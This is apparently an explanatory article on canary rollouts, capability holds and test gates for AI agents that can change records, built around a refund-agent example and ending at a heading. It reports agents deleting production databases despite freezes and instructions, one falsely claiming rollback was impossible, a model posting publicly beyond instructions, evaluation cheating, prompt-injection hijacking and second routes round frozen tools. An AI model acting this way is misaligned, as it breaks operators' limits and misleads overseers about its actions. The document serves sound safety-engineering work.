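# Canary rollouts and capability holds for AI agents with write access

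## What canary rollouts and capability holds are

Canary rollouts and capability holds are two ways to limit the harm an AI system can do once its developer lets it take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose a company's customer-service system reads complaints, looks up orders and drafts refunds, which a clerk checks and sends. The drafts have been good for months, and the company is about to let the system issue refunds itself. In a canary rollout, the company would turn this on for a few customers, rather than everyone at once, and compare the results with the clerk's. A capability hold would keep it off for everyone else until the system passed tests that the company wrote beforehand.

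The system in this example is an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or a company's own software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from language models that answer one question at a time, which keep no standing goal and change nothing outside the conversation. An agent has write access if it is allowed to change something outside itself, such as an order. With read access alone, it can only look the order up.

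Here, a "capability" is one kind of action that a given version of an agent is allowed to take in a given place, and that its operator can switch on or off separately. Issuing refunds in the web shop is one example. This meaning is narrower than the usual one in AI, which also covers skills such as arithmetic. The more finely a company divides its permissions, the more precisely it can choose which actions to switch on or off.

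A canary rollout gives a new version or capability to a small group first, and widens the group only if the agent behaves well there. Before each expansion there is a gate, a decision point where the capability must pass tests that the developer set in advance. Before the rollout begins, the company can do a shadow run, in which the agent proposes refunds on real complaints but no refunds are issued. A capability hold, or freeze, keeps a capability off for some or all users until the agent meets a stated condition. A hold can come before a first release or after something has gone wrong.

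### What a hold leaves running

A hold on issuing refunds stops them whichever version of the agent is running. A rollback returns the agent to its earlier version or setting, so if that version could also issue refunds, the agent still issues them. A shutdown stops the whole agent, including the drafts that a hold on issuing would still leave for the clerk to check.

A pause in training is different because it stops work on improving a model but leaves the copies already in use with all their permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes nearly the reverse. The company paused its staff's access to an internal model that had taken unwanted actions, worked on the model's training and safeguards while access was off, and then restored limited access.

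None of these measures undoes refunds that have already gone out. The company needs a compensating action for those, which is a second action that repairs the effect of the first, such as reclaiming the money.

### Canaries in ordinary software

A canary release gives a new version of software to a few users before everyone else. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners used to carry underground, because toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed the men. *Canary Release* (2014), a short reference article, describes the steps: install the new version on part of the machines, send a few selected users to it (some firms start with their own employees), watch what happens, and send more. If something goes wrong, the engineers route those users back to the old version. IMVU pioneered doing this automatically whenever business metrics showed a statistically significant drop.

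A canary rollout is more than a slow launch because engineers compare the new version with the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, calls the part of the service with the change the canary and the rest the control. Engineers compare the two over the same period because a before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the change with other differences, such as the difference between a Monday and a weekend.

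If a bad release fails 20% of the requests it handles, a canary rollout to 5% of traffic limits the failures to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests, compared with 20% if it were released to everyone. When the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the release system can return to the old version automatically.

That calculation assumes that all failures are about equally harmful. Google notes that its analysis covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks. The simplification is fair for pages that either load or fail to load. But if an agent emails one customer's order history to another, that leak does the same harm whether the agent was handling 1% of the traffic or all of it.

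### GPT-2 and the argument over it

AI developers adopted gradual release for a different reason, which was the worry that people would misuse a model. In February 2019, OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI at first withheld the full model, citing the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and published a version with 124 million parameters. In May the company named this approach "staged release", meaning that it would release larger models over time and evaluate the effects after each release. It published a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

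OpenAI set only loose conditions for moving between these stages. In August it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless findings from its research partners or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It did not specify how much misuse would be too much. By November OpenAI had survey results in which people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the small gap made the company more inclined to release it. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

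OpenAI could not undo the GPT-2 release. It had published the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. A developer can withdraw a model as long as the weights stay on its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI began in 2022 with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

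The GPT-2 release became contentious again in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new account of it. The document said the company had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at all mental work) to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI now expected steady progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-written the 2019 post, objected. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on expecting a jump.

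The 2019 texts mostly support Brundage's account. The February post gives misuse as the reason for caution and does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. But the staged plan seems to have come after the refusal. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revised stance. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version of the 2025 post in which OpenAI "didn't release" the model. The post now has "initially didn't release", which is closer to the facts.

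Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He read the post as requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone may slow a release. A hold reverses that burden by keeping the capability off until someone shows that it passes. When there is little evidence either way, as is usually the case in the first weeks, a hold delays a release that the rule Brundage feared would allow.

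Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a more practical objection to Nolan: iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. Letting an agent issue refunds instead of only drafting them may take one line in a settings file, but it greatly changes what can go wrong.

### Why the software recipe needs changing

Some companies already use ordinary canary rollouts for agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions on 1–5% of traffic while engineers watch satisfaction, errors and transfers to human staff. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) finds little formal work on canary releases for models whose incoming data shift over time, and write access adds further difficulties.

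The refund agent may handle a complaint correctly on Tuesday and handle the same complaint differently on Wednesday. Conventional software would usually handle it the same way both times, bugs included. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, for a total of 8,000 runs. Identical inputs led to between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where the agent took at most two different sequences, and 41–65% where it took four or more.

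These figures come from question answering and may not transfer to agents that move money. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on search-only agents, and adds that with write access, variation could mean a second run sends the same email twice. One clean run is therefore weak evidence, and so is a clean replay of an old failure, because, as OpenAI warns, the model may not repeat the bad action every time.

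It is also harder to tell what counts as a new version. A change to an agent's model, prompt (its standing instructions), tools or permissions can alter what it does. Rewording one sentence about goodwill gestures in the refund policy might be enough. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as possible parts of a release.

Teams running agents in production use similar rules. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes putting model changes through the same evaluation process as prompt changes. In *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that diagnose faults in recommender systems, engineers retest their prompts against past results before upgrading the model. A canary result applies only to the combination of parts that was tested, so if someone changes the refund tool halfway through, the evidence from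 the first half is about a different agent.

An agent's errors may also surface too late for a canary rollout to catch. *Canary Release* describes a rollout as taking minutes or hours, which suits software that fails visibly. A wrong refund produces no error message and may go unnoticed until an accountant reconciles the month, if anyone notices it at all. Satisfaction scores may even rise in the meantime, because few customers complain about being refunded too much. Long tasks add to the delay. Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, and OpenAI describes models whose work on a task may run for days or even weeks. Each step in such a trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task) can look acceptable even when the trajectory leads to an outcome that no one would have approved.

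The control also stops being a clean comparison, because both versions of the refund agent read and write the same customer records. A refund from the canary may change how the old version handles that customer's next message. Google warns of this kind of interaction even in ordinary services, and it is normal with agents whose purpose is to change records.

### Restoring a configuration does not undo an action

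Software and agents differ most in how they are rolled back. Rerouting users works well for a web page because a failed page load has few lasting effects. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), whose case study is agents with physical bodies, contrasts this with rolling back an agent's capability, which requires the operator to restore the earlier version and verify the state again. These steps repair only the agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside it, and calls for transaction controls and procedures for compensating actions wherever an agent's tools can have serious consequences.

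A small accident at OpenAI shows how quickly an action's effects can become impossible to undo. The company had told its internal model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model also opened a pull request, a proposal to add code, in the public repository of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already read it and used the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, which an outside firm was testing on the same contest. The contest probably benefited, but if the request had contained customer data, closing it would have been too late to keep the data private.

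Compensating actions can repair part of the damage. The refund company can ask for its money back, but some customers will have spent it, others will refuse, and the request is another message that can go to the wrong person. Even less can be recovered after an email leaks.

### From sandbox to full release

These difficulties are a reason to do more of the testing before the agent first acts unsupervised. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* says that splitting live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. It suggests a shadow run or human approval of actions for an agent that modifies records.

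Shadow runs have a precedent in teeing, Google's term for copying live traffic to a new version and discarding its responses. With agents, this technique can't show what the agent would do after its first refund, because the refund never happens. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment in which actions have no outside effect, lets the agent continue past that point but is less realistic.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* reports a recommendation to promote agents through replay, sandbox, canary, independent review and wider release. For the refund agent, with a gate before each new stage, a fuller sequence would be:

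1. Sandbox: the agent issues refunds in a copy of the shop, with invented customers and no real money.
2. Shadow run: it proposes refunds on real complaints, and the company compares them with the clerk's decisions.
3. Approval: it operates the real payment tool, but each refund waits for the clerk's consent.
4. Staff release: it issues refunds unaided on employees' own orders.
5. Customer canary: it does the same for a few customers.
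6. Wider release: the company adds customers group by group.
7. Full release: every customer has it, and the company keeps the monitoring and the off switch.

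## Splitting write access into parts that can be frozen separately

If a support agent uses one key to the customer database for all its work, stopping its refunds also stops its notes and emails. Managers will hesitate to do that over a few odd refunds. The first step in splitting up the access is to list everything the agent can change.

Suppose the refund agent now belongs to a software company that runs customer support for 400 businesses. Each business is a tenant, a customer organisation whose data and settings the service keeps separate from other tenants'. The people who write in are the businesses' customers. The agent's five write actions are adding a note to a customer's record, sending an email, issuing a refund, changing a subscription and deleting an account. At full volume it would issue 100,000 refunds and delete 2,000 accounts a month, an average of 250 refunds and five deletions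 per business.

### Listing what the agent can change

An engineer should list the operations an agent can perform by going through its credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. For each credential, the engineer writes down every operation the system would accept with it, including those the agent isn't meant to perform. The agent's job description is a poor substitute because it covers only the intended operations.

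GitHub, which hosts software projects, has published a list of this kind for Agentic Workflows, its system for having agents fix documentation, write tests and propose code changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* divides write access into about fifty types, most of them with a limit. By default, an agent may open one issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and close up to ten pull requests per run. Merging a pull request has its own switch.

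According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, the system blocks any change that a workflow's author has not declared. However, if the author declares nothing, the agent may still open one issue per run unless the author turns that off by name. Defaults like this also belong on the list.

How finely to divide the actions is a matter of judgement. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, gives a hypothetical example of a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier. Company policy requires extra approval above $50,000, so the payment system holds the payment until the approval arrives. Here, preparing and sending a payment are separate capabilities, and sending is divided further by amount.

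The support company could split refunds in the same way. But each part then needs its own tests, and a company with 200 switches may lose track of which ones are on. An action is worth dividing when one part of it could do much more harm than the rest.

### Four questions for each action

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. Conventus Law's summary of the IMDA framework also lists the sensitivity of the data and the agent's links to outside systems. Cyber-security agencies from five countries advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods for testing agents mature. Their advice appears in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as quoted by TinyFish.

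A company deciding what to freeze can reduce most of this to four questions. Can anyone undo the action? How many people or records does one call affect? Who bears the loss? How soon would someone notice an error? The company decides how much autonomy to give the agent after answering these questions, so autonomy is not one of them.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one call | Who bears the loss | When someone would notice |
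|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note | Yes, by deleting it | One customer's record | The business, in staff time | When a colleague next opens the record |
| Send an email | No | One person, or a whole list if the tool accepts one | The recipient, or anyone whose data it contains | Within hours if the recipient complains, otherwise perhaps never |
| Issue a refund | Partly, by asking for the money back | One payment | The business | At the end of the month, when accountants reconcile the books |
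| Change a subscription | Mostly, by restoring the old plan | One account and everyone who uses it | The customer who pays too much, or the business that charges too little | At the next invoice |
| Delete an account | Only from a backup | One account and its whole history | The account holder and the business | At the next login |

Scoring each answer and adding up the scores would be a mistake. A leaked email may reach only one person, who reports it within the hour, but those two good answers do not make up for the leak being irreversible.

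The delay before anyone notices a mistake matters most for frequent actions. Suppose one in 1,000 refunds and one in 1,000 deletions are wrong. If the agent issues 100,000 refunds a month and the accountants find the wrong ones only at the end of the month, 100 will have gone out by then. Daily checks would cut that to three or four. If an account holder reports a wrong deletion after three days, the agent will have deleted about 200 more accounts, with an expected 0.2 mistakes among them. Noticing sooner would prevent little further harm, because most of the harm is in the deletion that has already happened. The company can limit bad refunds by freezing refund access quickly, but it has to stop a bad deletion before the call goes through.

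Who bears the loss matters because the software company saves the labour while someone else may pay for the mistakes. A wrong refund comes out of a tenant's account, so a company that counted only its own losses would release the refund capability too early.

Notes are mostly harmless, as the table suggests, but the agent reads them too. If it wrongly records that a customer is entitled to a full refund, it may act on that note a week later. Such notes can pile up during a freeze on refunds, and the agent may act on them once the company lifts the freeze.

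### From reports to direct writes

Once the company has sorted the actions, it can choose how much freedom the agent gets with each. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out a ladder with four rungs:

1. Report-only: the agent reports what it finds and changes nothing.
2. Staged: the agent does the whole task, but the system shows a preview of each write and does not carry it out.
3. Shadow evaluation: the system carries out the writes on a safe target outside production, such as a temporary repository.
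4. Direct production writes: the changes take effect on the live system.

A shadow run corresponds to GitHub's staged mode, not its shadow evaluation. In GitHub's shadow evaluation, the writes take effect, but only in a place where they can do no harm.

GitHub recommends previews when the main doubt is about the agent's judgement. A reviewer can read a proposed $40 refund and decide whether the customer deserved it, but the preview can't show whether two runs that start at the same moment will both refund the same order. The company needs shadow evaluation to find that out. GitHub recommends it for problems such as simultaneous runs, duplicate writes and permissions that span repositories.

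GitHub also advises teams collecting this evidence to save what the agent predicted when it made the decision, because reconstructing it from logs later is unreliable. They should also record who made each later correction, since some edits are poor evidence that the agent was wrong. A clerk who raises a refund may be fixing the agent's mistake, or may have received a photograph of the broken goods the next day.

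An agent can have different levels of access for different actions. GitHub's *Staged Mode* includes a configuration in which the agent only previews pull requests but posts comments normally. The support company could similarly let its agent add notes directly, preview refunds without issuing them, and recommend deletions for a person to carry out.

In GitHub's system, the setting for one type of write overrides the global setting. A team that switches the global setting to preview in an emergency could therefore still get live writes from any type whose own setting has preview turned off. In an emergency freeze, the global setting should take priority.

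Sure describes a similar set of deployment readiness levels. A Level 0 agent works only in a sandbox, without tools that change anything. At Level 1 it finds and summarises approved information. At Level 2 it prepares actions that a person must approve, and at Level 3 it carries out limited actions within set rules. A Level 4 agent runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records that let the company replay the agent's decisions. Sure advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2.

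GitHub's ladder has no step where a person approves each live write, which Sure provides at Level 2. Sure has no level where the agent's writes take effect in a disposable copy, so problems such as double refunds might first appear with real money. For refunds, the support company would want both the disposable copy and approval of each live write.

A bigger problem is that Sure assigns one level to the whole agent. The support agent might deserve Level 3 for notes and Level 1 for deletions. A single level either delays notes until deletions are safe or lets deletions go live along with the notes. Sure says that an agent able to initiate refunds needs stronger evidence than one that summarises public FAQ pages, and the same reasoning applies to two actions of one agent. Sure's cases are invented, so they illustrate the levels but don't show that companies using the levels have fewer accidents.

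Researchers, AI developers and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on a looser principle, which they called validated deployment. Criteria for evaluating, releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent should match its autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. The principle doesn't define levels of access or thresholds, so a company can't use it to decide whether an agent may issue live refunds. It does give the company a reason to reassess an agent when the setting changes. For example, an agent approved for direct writes at a shoe shop may need to go back to previews at a pharmacy.

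### Where a freeze has to act

An operator can write "do not issue refunds" into an agent's prompt, but the agent can still issue them. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, lost a database in a similar way in July 2025 while trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

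Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves less weight. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data by hand. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. A company should test beforehand whether it can undo an action by trying a restore, rather than rely on the agent's answer afterwards.

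The agent could delete the data because it still had access to the production database during the freeze. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a safeguard that did not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

To freeze refunds, the support company can act in three places outside the model:

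- In the credentials, it can withdraw permission to make payments.
- In the tool server, the program that passes the agent's calls to other systems, it can refuse every refund request.
- In the network rules, it can block the agent's machine from reaching the payment provider directly.

The tool server allows the finest control. It could refuse refunds above $50, or refunds for one tenant, and let the rest through. Network rules are cruder, but they also help against forgotten credentials.

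GitHub combines all three. In *Under the hood* (2026), its engineers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. They run the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall and keep the credentials for its tools in a separate gateway. The agent has read-only permissions by default, as GitHub explains elsewhere, and can only request writes. After it finishes, other software checks the type, number and content of the requested writes, and a separate job with write permission carries out those that pass.

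This delay lets the company stop a write that the agent has already requested, provided the tool server checks for a freeze right before executing the write. If the server checks only when the agent makes the request, refunds already in the queue will go out after the freeze begins.

Even with a cap of one refund per run, 100,000 runs could produce 100,000 refunds. To limit the total, a company needs a daily cap across all runs, plus a cap for each tenant if it wants to protect each business.

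Freezing one action can also leave a task half finished. For example, an agent might email a customer that a refund is on its way, and the tool server might then block the refund because refunds are frozen. The customer would be left with a false promise. GitHub's system partly addresses this by letting an agent mark one write as dependent on another. The dependent write runs only if the earlier one has succeeded, and a previewed write does not count as a success. If the email depended on the refund, freezing the refund would stop the email too.

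But the dependency applies only if the agent chooses to declare it. For promises about money, the company would do better to enforce the order of writes in the tool server. Dependencies also don't reverse writes that have already succeeded, so the refund has to come before the email.

During a freeze, the prompt is still useful for telling the agent which actions are disabled. An agent told that refunds are off can say so and pass the customer to a clerk. Without that information, it may waste time retrying or look for another way to finish the task.

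### Actions with a second route

An agent can sometimes find another way easily. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent, a Cursor tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

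The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes the company's head, Jeremy Crane, as saying that nobody there knew the token also gave access to the rest of Railway's interface, including the command to delete volumes. The whole incident took nine seconds. An inventory of what Railway would accept from the token would have included the deletion, which an inventory based on the token's purpose would have missed.

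The volume also held the backups, so the same call destroyed both the data and the backups. Beforehand, PocketOS might reasonably have said that it could undo a deletion because it had backups. Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends on keeping whatever is needed to undo it, such as backups, out of the agent's reach.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final. The support company could copy this by replacing "delete an account" with "schedule an account for deletion". At 2,000 deletions a month, about 130 accounts would be waiting at any time. The delay makes a mistake reversible only if someone notices it within two days, so the company should also notify the account holder when the waiting period starts. Otherwise, someone who logs in once a month won't find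 out in time.

A general shell, which lets an agent run almost any command on a computer, gives the agent many other ways to perform a frozen action. If the company freezes its refund tool but leaves the agent with a shell and a payment credential, the agent can send the same request directly to the payment provider. Keeping the credential in a file the agent has no reason to open is not enough. GitHub warns that an agent with a shell can search configuration files and logs for credentials, particularly after a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or message the agent reads.

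Second routes can also run through ordinary business processes. In the support company, these might all lead to a refund while the refund tool is off:

- The agent cancels a subscription, and the billing system automatically repays the unused months.
- It emails a clerk at the business and asks for the refund.
- It adds a note that another automated process treats as an approval.
- It starts a second agent that still has the permission.

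The last of these is a practical concern, because GitHub's list of writes includes starting other workflows and creating new agent sessions. An engineer can find such routes by starting from the effect, money leaving a tenant's account, and working backwards to every system that can cause it. The company then has to decide which routes to close. It would probably block the automatic repayment but allow the email, because a person reads the email before any money moves.

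Closing every route can interfere with an agent's work. GitHub's engineers acknowledge that coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and project files, so they let the agent read most of the host machine's files but restrict where it can write. They describe the design in detail but don't report how often it has stopped a harmful write, and GitHub's *gh-aw*, the system's project page, warns that things can still go wrong even under careful human supervision.

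The support company can at least check its own freeze. With refunds switched off, an engineer uses the agent's credentials to try to issue a refund on a test account by every route on the list, and confirms that no money moves. The engineer should repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool or changes a permission, since either can open a route that was closed.

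## Setting the tests a capability must pass

Once the support company can reliably switch refunds on and off, it should write down, before running any tests, what evidence would justify switching them on. A team that sees the results first can usually find a reason to pass its agent, perhaps by deciding that the two customers who got wrong refunds were too unusual to count.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out a detailed gate of this kind as part of its Evidence-Governed Evolution framework. The paper is mainly about agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory, but its rules work equally well for versions that engineers write.

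### Writing the gate before the results come in

The company starts by locking the candidate, the version it wants to test, so that nobody changes its model, prompt, tools or permissions until the test is over. (The paper's term is "freezing" the candidate, which is different from freezing a capability.)

It then tests the candidate on fresh cases that nobody used while building it. For the refund agent, these could be complaints that arrived after the lock. If an engineer reads the failures and rewrites the prompt, those cases are no longer fresh, and the rewritten agent needs new ones. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack known software flaws. But OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the answers may have been in the model's training data, so it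 built an internal version of the benchmark labelled June–August 2026.

Next, the company sets its margins. It names at least one thing the candidate must do better, and by how much. It also lists the abilities the candidate must keep, with the largest loss it would accept in each. For example, the refund agent might have to raise the share of complaints it settles correctly by five percentage points, while the share of fraudulent claims it spots falls by no more than one point.

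Some requirements should be pass-or-fail permission checks, separate from the scores. The refund agent, for example, must never refund more than the customer paid or send money to a different card. An agent that fails one of these checks fails the gate, however many complaints it settles. Ordinary software can enforce most of them. The framework allows AI classifiers to help sort cases, but advises against relying on a classifier alone where a violation would be unacceptable.

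In symbols, a candidate passes if

(∃ r ∈ J: Lᵣ ≥ δᵣ) and (∀ r ∈ K: Lᵣ ≥ −εᵣ) and (∀ m ∈ G: Gₘ = true).

The candidate must be clearly better than an older version on at least one goal for improvement in the set J, must not be much worse on any protected ability in the set K, and must pass every permission check in the set G. For each measure r, Lᵣ is a cautious estimate of the candidate's advantage over the older version, δᵣ is the smallest worthwhile improvement, and εᵣ is the largest tolerable loss.

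The tests compare a new version with the one now in use on the goals, and with a reference version that stays the same across updates on the protected abilities. Without a fixed reference, an agent could lose one point in fraud detection at each of ten updates, pass every comparison with its predecessor, and end up ten points worse. The refund agent has no older version that issues refunds, so the company would have to compare its decisions with the clerk's on the same complaints.

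The company calculates the cautious estimate L by subtracting two allowances from the average advantage it observed. The first allowance is for luck and equals √(2 ln(1/e)/n), where n is the number of cases and e is the chance of error the company accepts. The second is for bias in the grader. For instance, a language model that grades refund decisions may favour an agent that explains itself confidently. To measure this bias, the company scores a separate sample of cases using a more trustworthy procedure, such as careful human review.

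With three measures, a total error budget of 5% and 5,000 cases in each sample, these allowances subtract about 14 points from the first candidate's result, even if the grader shows no bias. The company therefore couldn't confirm a ten-point improvement. The result would be inconclusive, and refunds would stay off, as they would after a failure. The company should still record the two outcomes differently, because a larger test, planned in advance, might settle an inconclusive result, whereas a failed agent needs fixing.

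The paper tests the rule only by simulation. Each setting had 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being harmful. When the grader overrated candidates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule without the grader check accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns. The full rule accepted none, although with 5,000 cases per sample it rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates. When the sample for checking the grader was unrepresentative, the full rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

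The paper acknowledges that no real agent took part and that a study with one is still needed. The simulation therefore shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that a company using the gate would have fewer accidents.

A version that goes through the whole process has four states. It is a *candidate* while it is locked and under test, and *audit-passed* once it meets all three conditions. It then becomes a *canary*, running with limited traffic, permissions or workload. If it meets the criteria the company fixed for the canary, it is *committed* and becomes the standard version. If it fails as a canary, the company restores the old version and carries out whatever compensating actions it can.

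### How many clean runs are enough

An average score is a poor way to catch rare, serious errors. An agent that deletes the wrong account once in 1,000 test runs loses only a tenth of a percentage point from its score. For errors like this, the company needs a separate limit on how often they happen, and enough test runs to show that the agent is below it.

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. Its chance of getting through n runs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

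(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

An agent with a higher error rate than this would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. In the simulation above, the full rule accepted no harmful candidates in 3,000 campaigns. The approximate formula gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for that result, close to the paper's exact figure of 9.98 × 10⁻⁴.

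Suppose the support company has calculated from its possible losses that it can accept one wrong refund in 1,000 and one wrong deletion in 12,500. The refund limit requires about 3,000 refunds without an error, which is less than a day's work at full volume. The deletion limit requires about 37,500 deletions without an error. At 2,000 a month, that would take almost 19 months of live deletions, and any mistakes would harm account holders.

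Sandbox tests can fill part of the gap. The company could run 37,500 deletions in a copy of its database within days, but the result would apply only to the kinds of accounts in the copy. The number of different situations matters more than the number of runs. If engineers write 500 scenarios and run each one 75 times, they get 37,500 runs but test only 500 situations.

Human approval can also make the agent's limit easier to meet. Suppose a clerk reviews every deletion and catches nine out of ten wrong ones. The agent could then propose one wrong deletion in 1,250, and only one in 12,500 would get through. Showing that the agent meets this easier limit takes 3,750 clean proposals, or just under two months. The company would have to test the clerk as well, since a person who has approved hundreds of correct deletions in a row may stop reading them. It could mix deliberately wrong proposals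 with real ones and block the wrong ones from being carried out.

A run counts as clean only after someone has checked it, so the company would have to check all 3,000 refunds by hand or wait for the accountants.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the company fixed the length of the test in advance. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 refunds is right at the limit and has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 refunds without an error. If the team retests it after every failure, with 3,000 new refunds each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

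It is worse if the team watches live results and stops as soon as it has seen 3,000 clean refunds in a row. The same agent will pass after about 19,000 refunds on average, which takes less than six days at full volume, and it is more than 99% likely to pass within a month.

Evidence-Governed Evolution gives each new attempt at a test a smaller share of the 5% error budget, in proportion to 1/j² for attempt number j. For the refund limit alone, this schedule would require about 3,500 clean refunds on the first attempt, 4,900 on the second and 8,100 on the tenth. The attempt number doesn't reset after a rejection or a rollback. If a team watches results continuously, the framework calls for either statistical methods designed for repeated looks or fixed limits, such as stopping at the second wrong refund.

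A company that expects an occasional error can also allow at most one in about 4,750 refunds, which gives the same limit of 1 in 1,000 as allowing none in 3,000. But it must choose between the two rules before the test starts.

### Long tasks, hostile inputs and dead ends

Many clean runs are little help if every run is easy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of the tests covered matters such as security, performance, privacy or recovery from faults. Because developers have no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient, as the paper also points out, each team has to make its own list of tests.

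The tests should include long tasks because an early mistake can go unnoticed for many steps. Huo and colleagues say that an agent fixing a software problem often takes more than 40 steps, and they argue that tests should check the whole trajectory as well as the final answer. For example, a refund agent might open three other customers' records before sending the right customer the correct $40. A test that checked only the payment would pass that run. Testers should also examine the database after each run, since the agent may report one refund when it issued two.

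Checking the trajectory also helps testers spot agents that score well by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

Hostile inputs, such as prompt injections, belong on the list too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The team found two security flaws that it at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites. A company that tested the software and the model separately might have missed this attack.

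The 3/n rule doesn't apply to hostile inputs in the same way, because ordinary complaints arrive more or less at random, while an attacker who finds one message that works will send it again. If the refund agent resists 2,999 hostile messages and obeys one, the company should treat that as a failure and fix it before turning refunds on.

The tests also need tasks that the agent can't finish by permitted means. The payment provider may be down, the order may be missing, or the company may have put refunds on hold. In each case, the agent should stop and pass the complaint to a clerk. Test writers can easily leave these tasks out because a normal test has a right answer for the agent to reach. Several cyber exercises in 2026 showed what can happen when an agent finds no permitted way to succeed, or can't find one quickly.

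### When the test itself does harm

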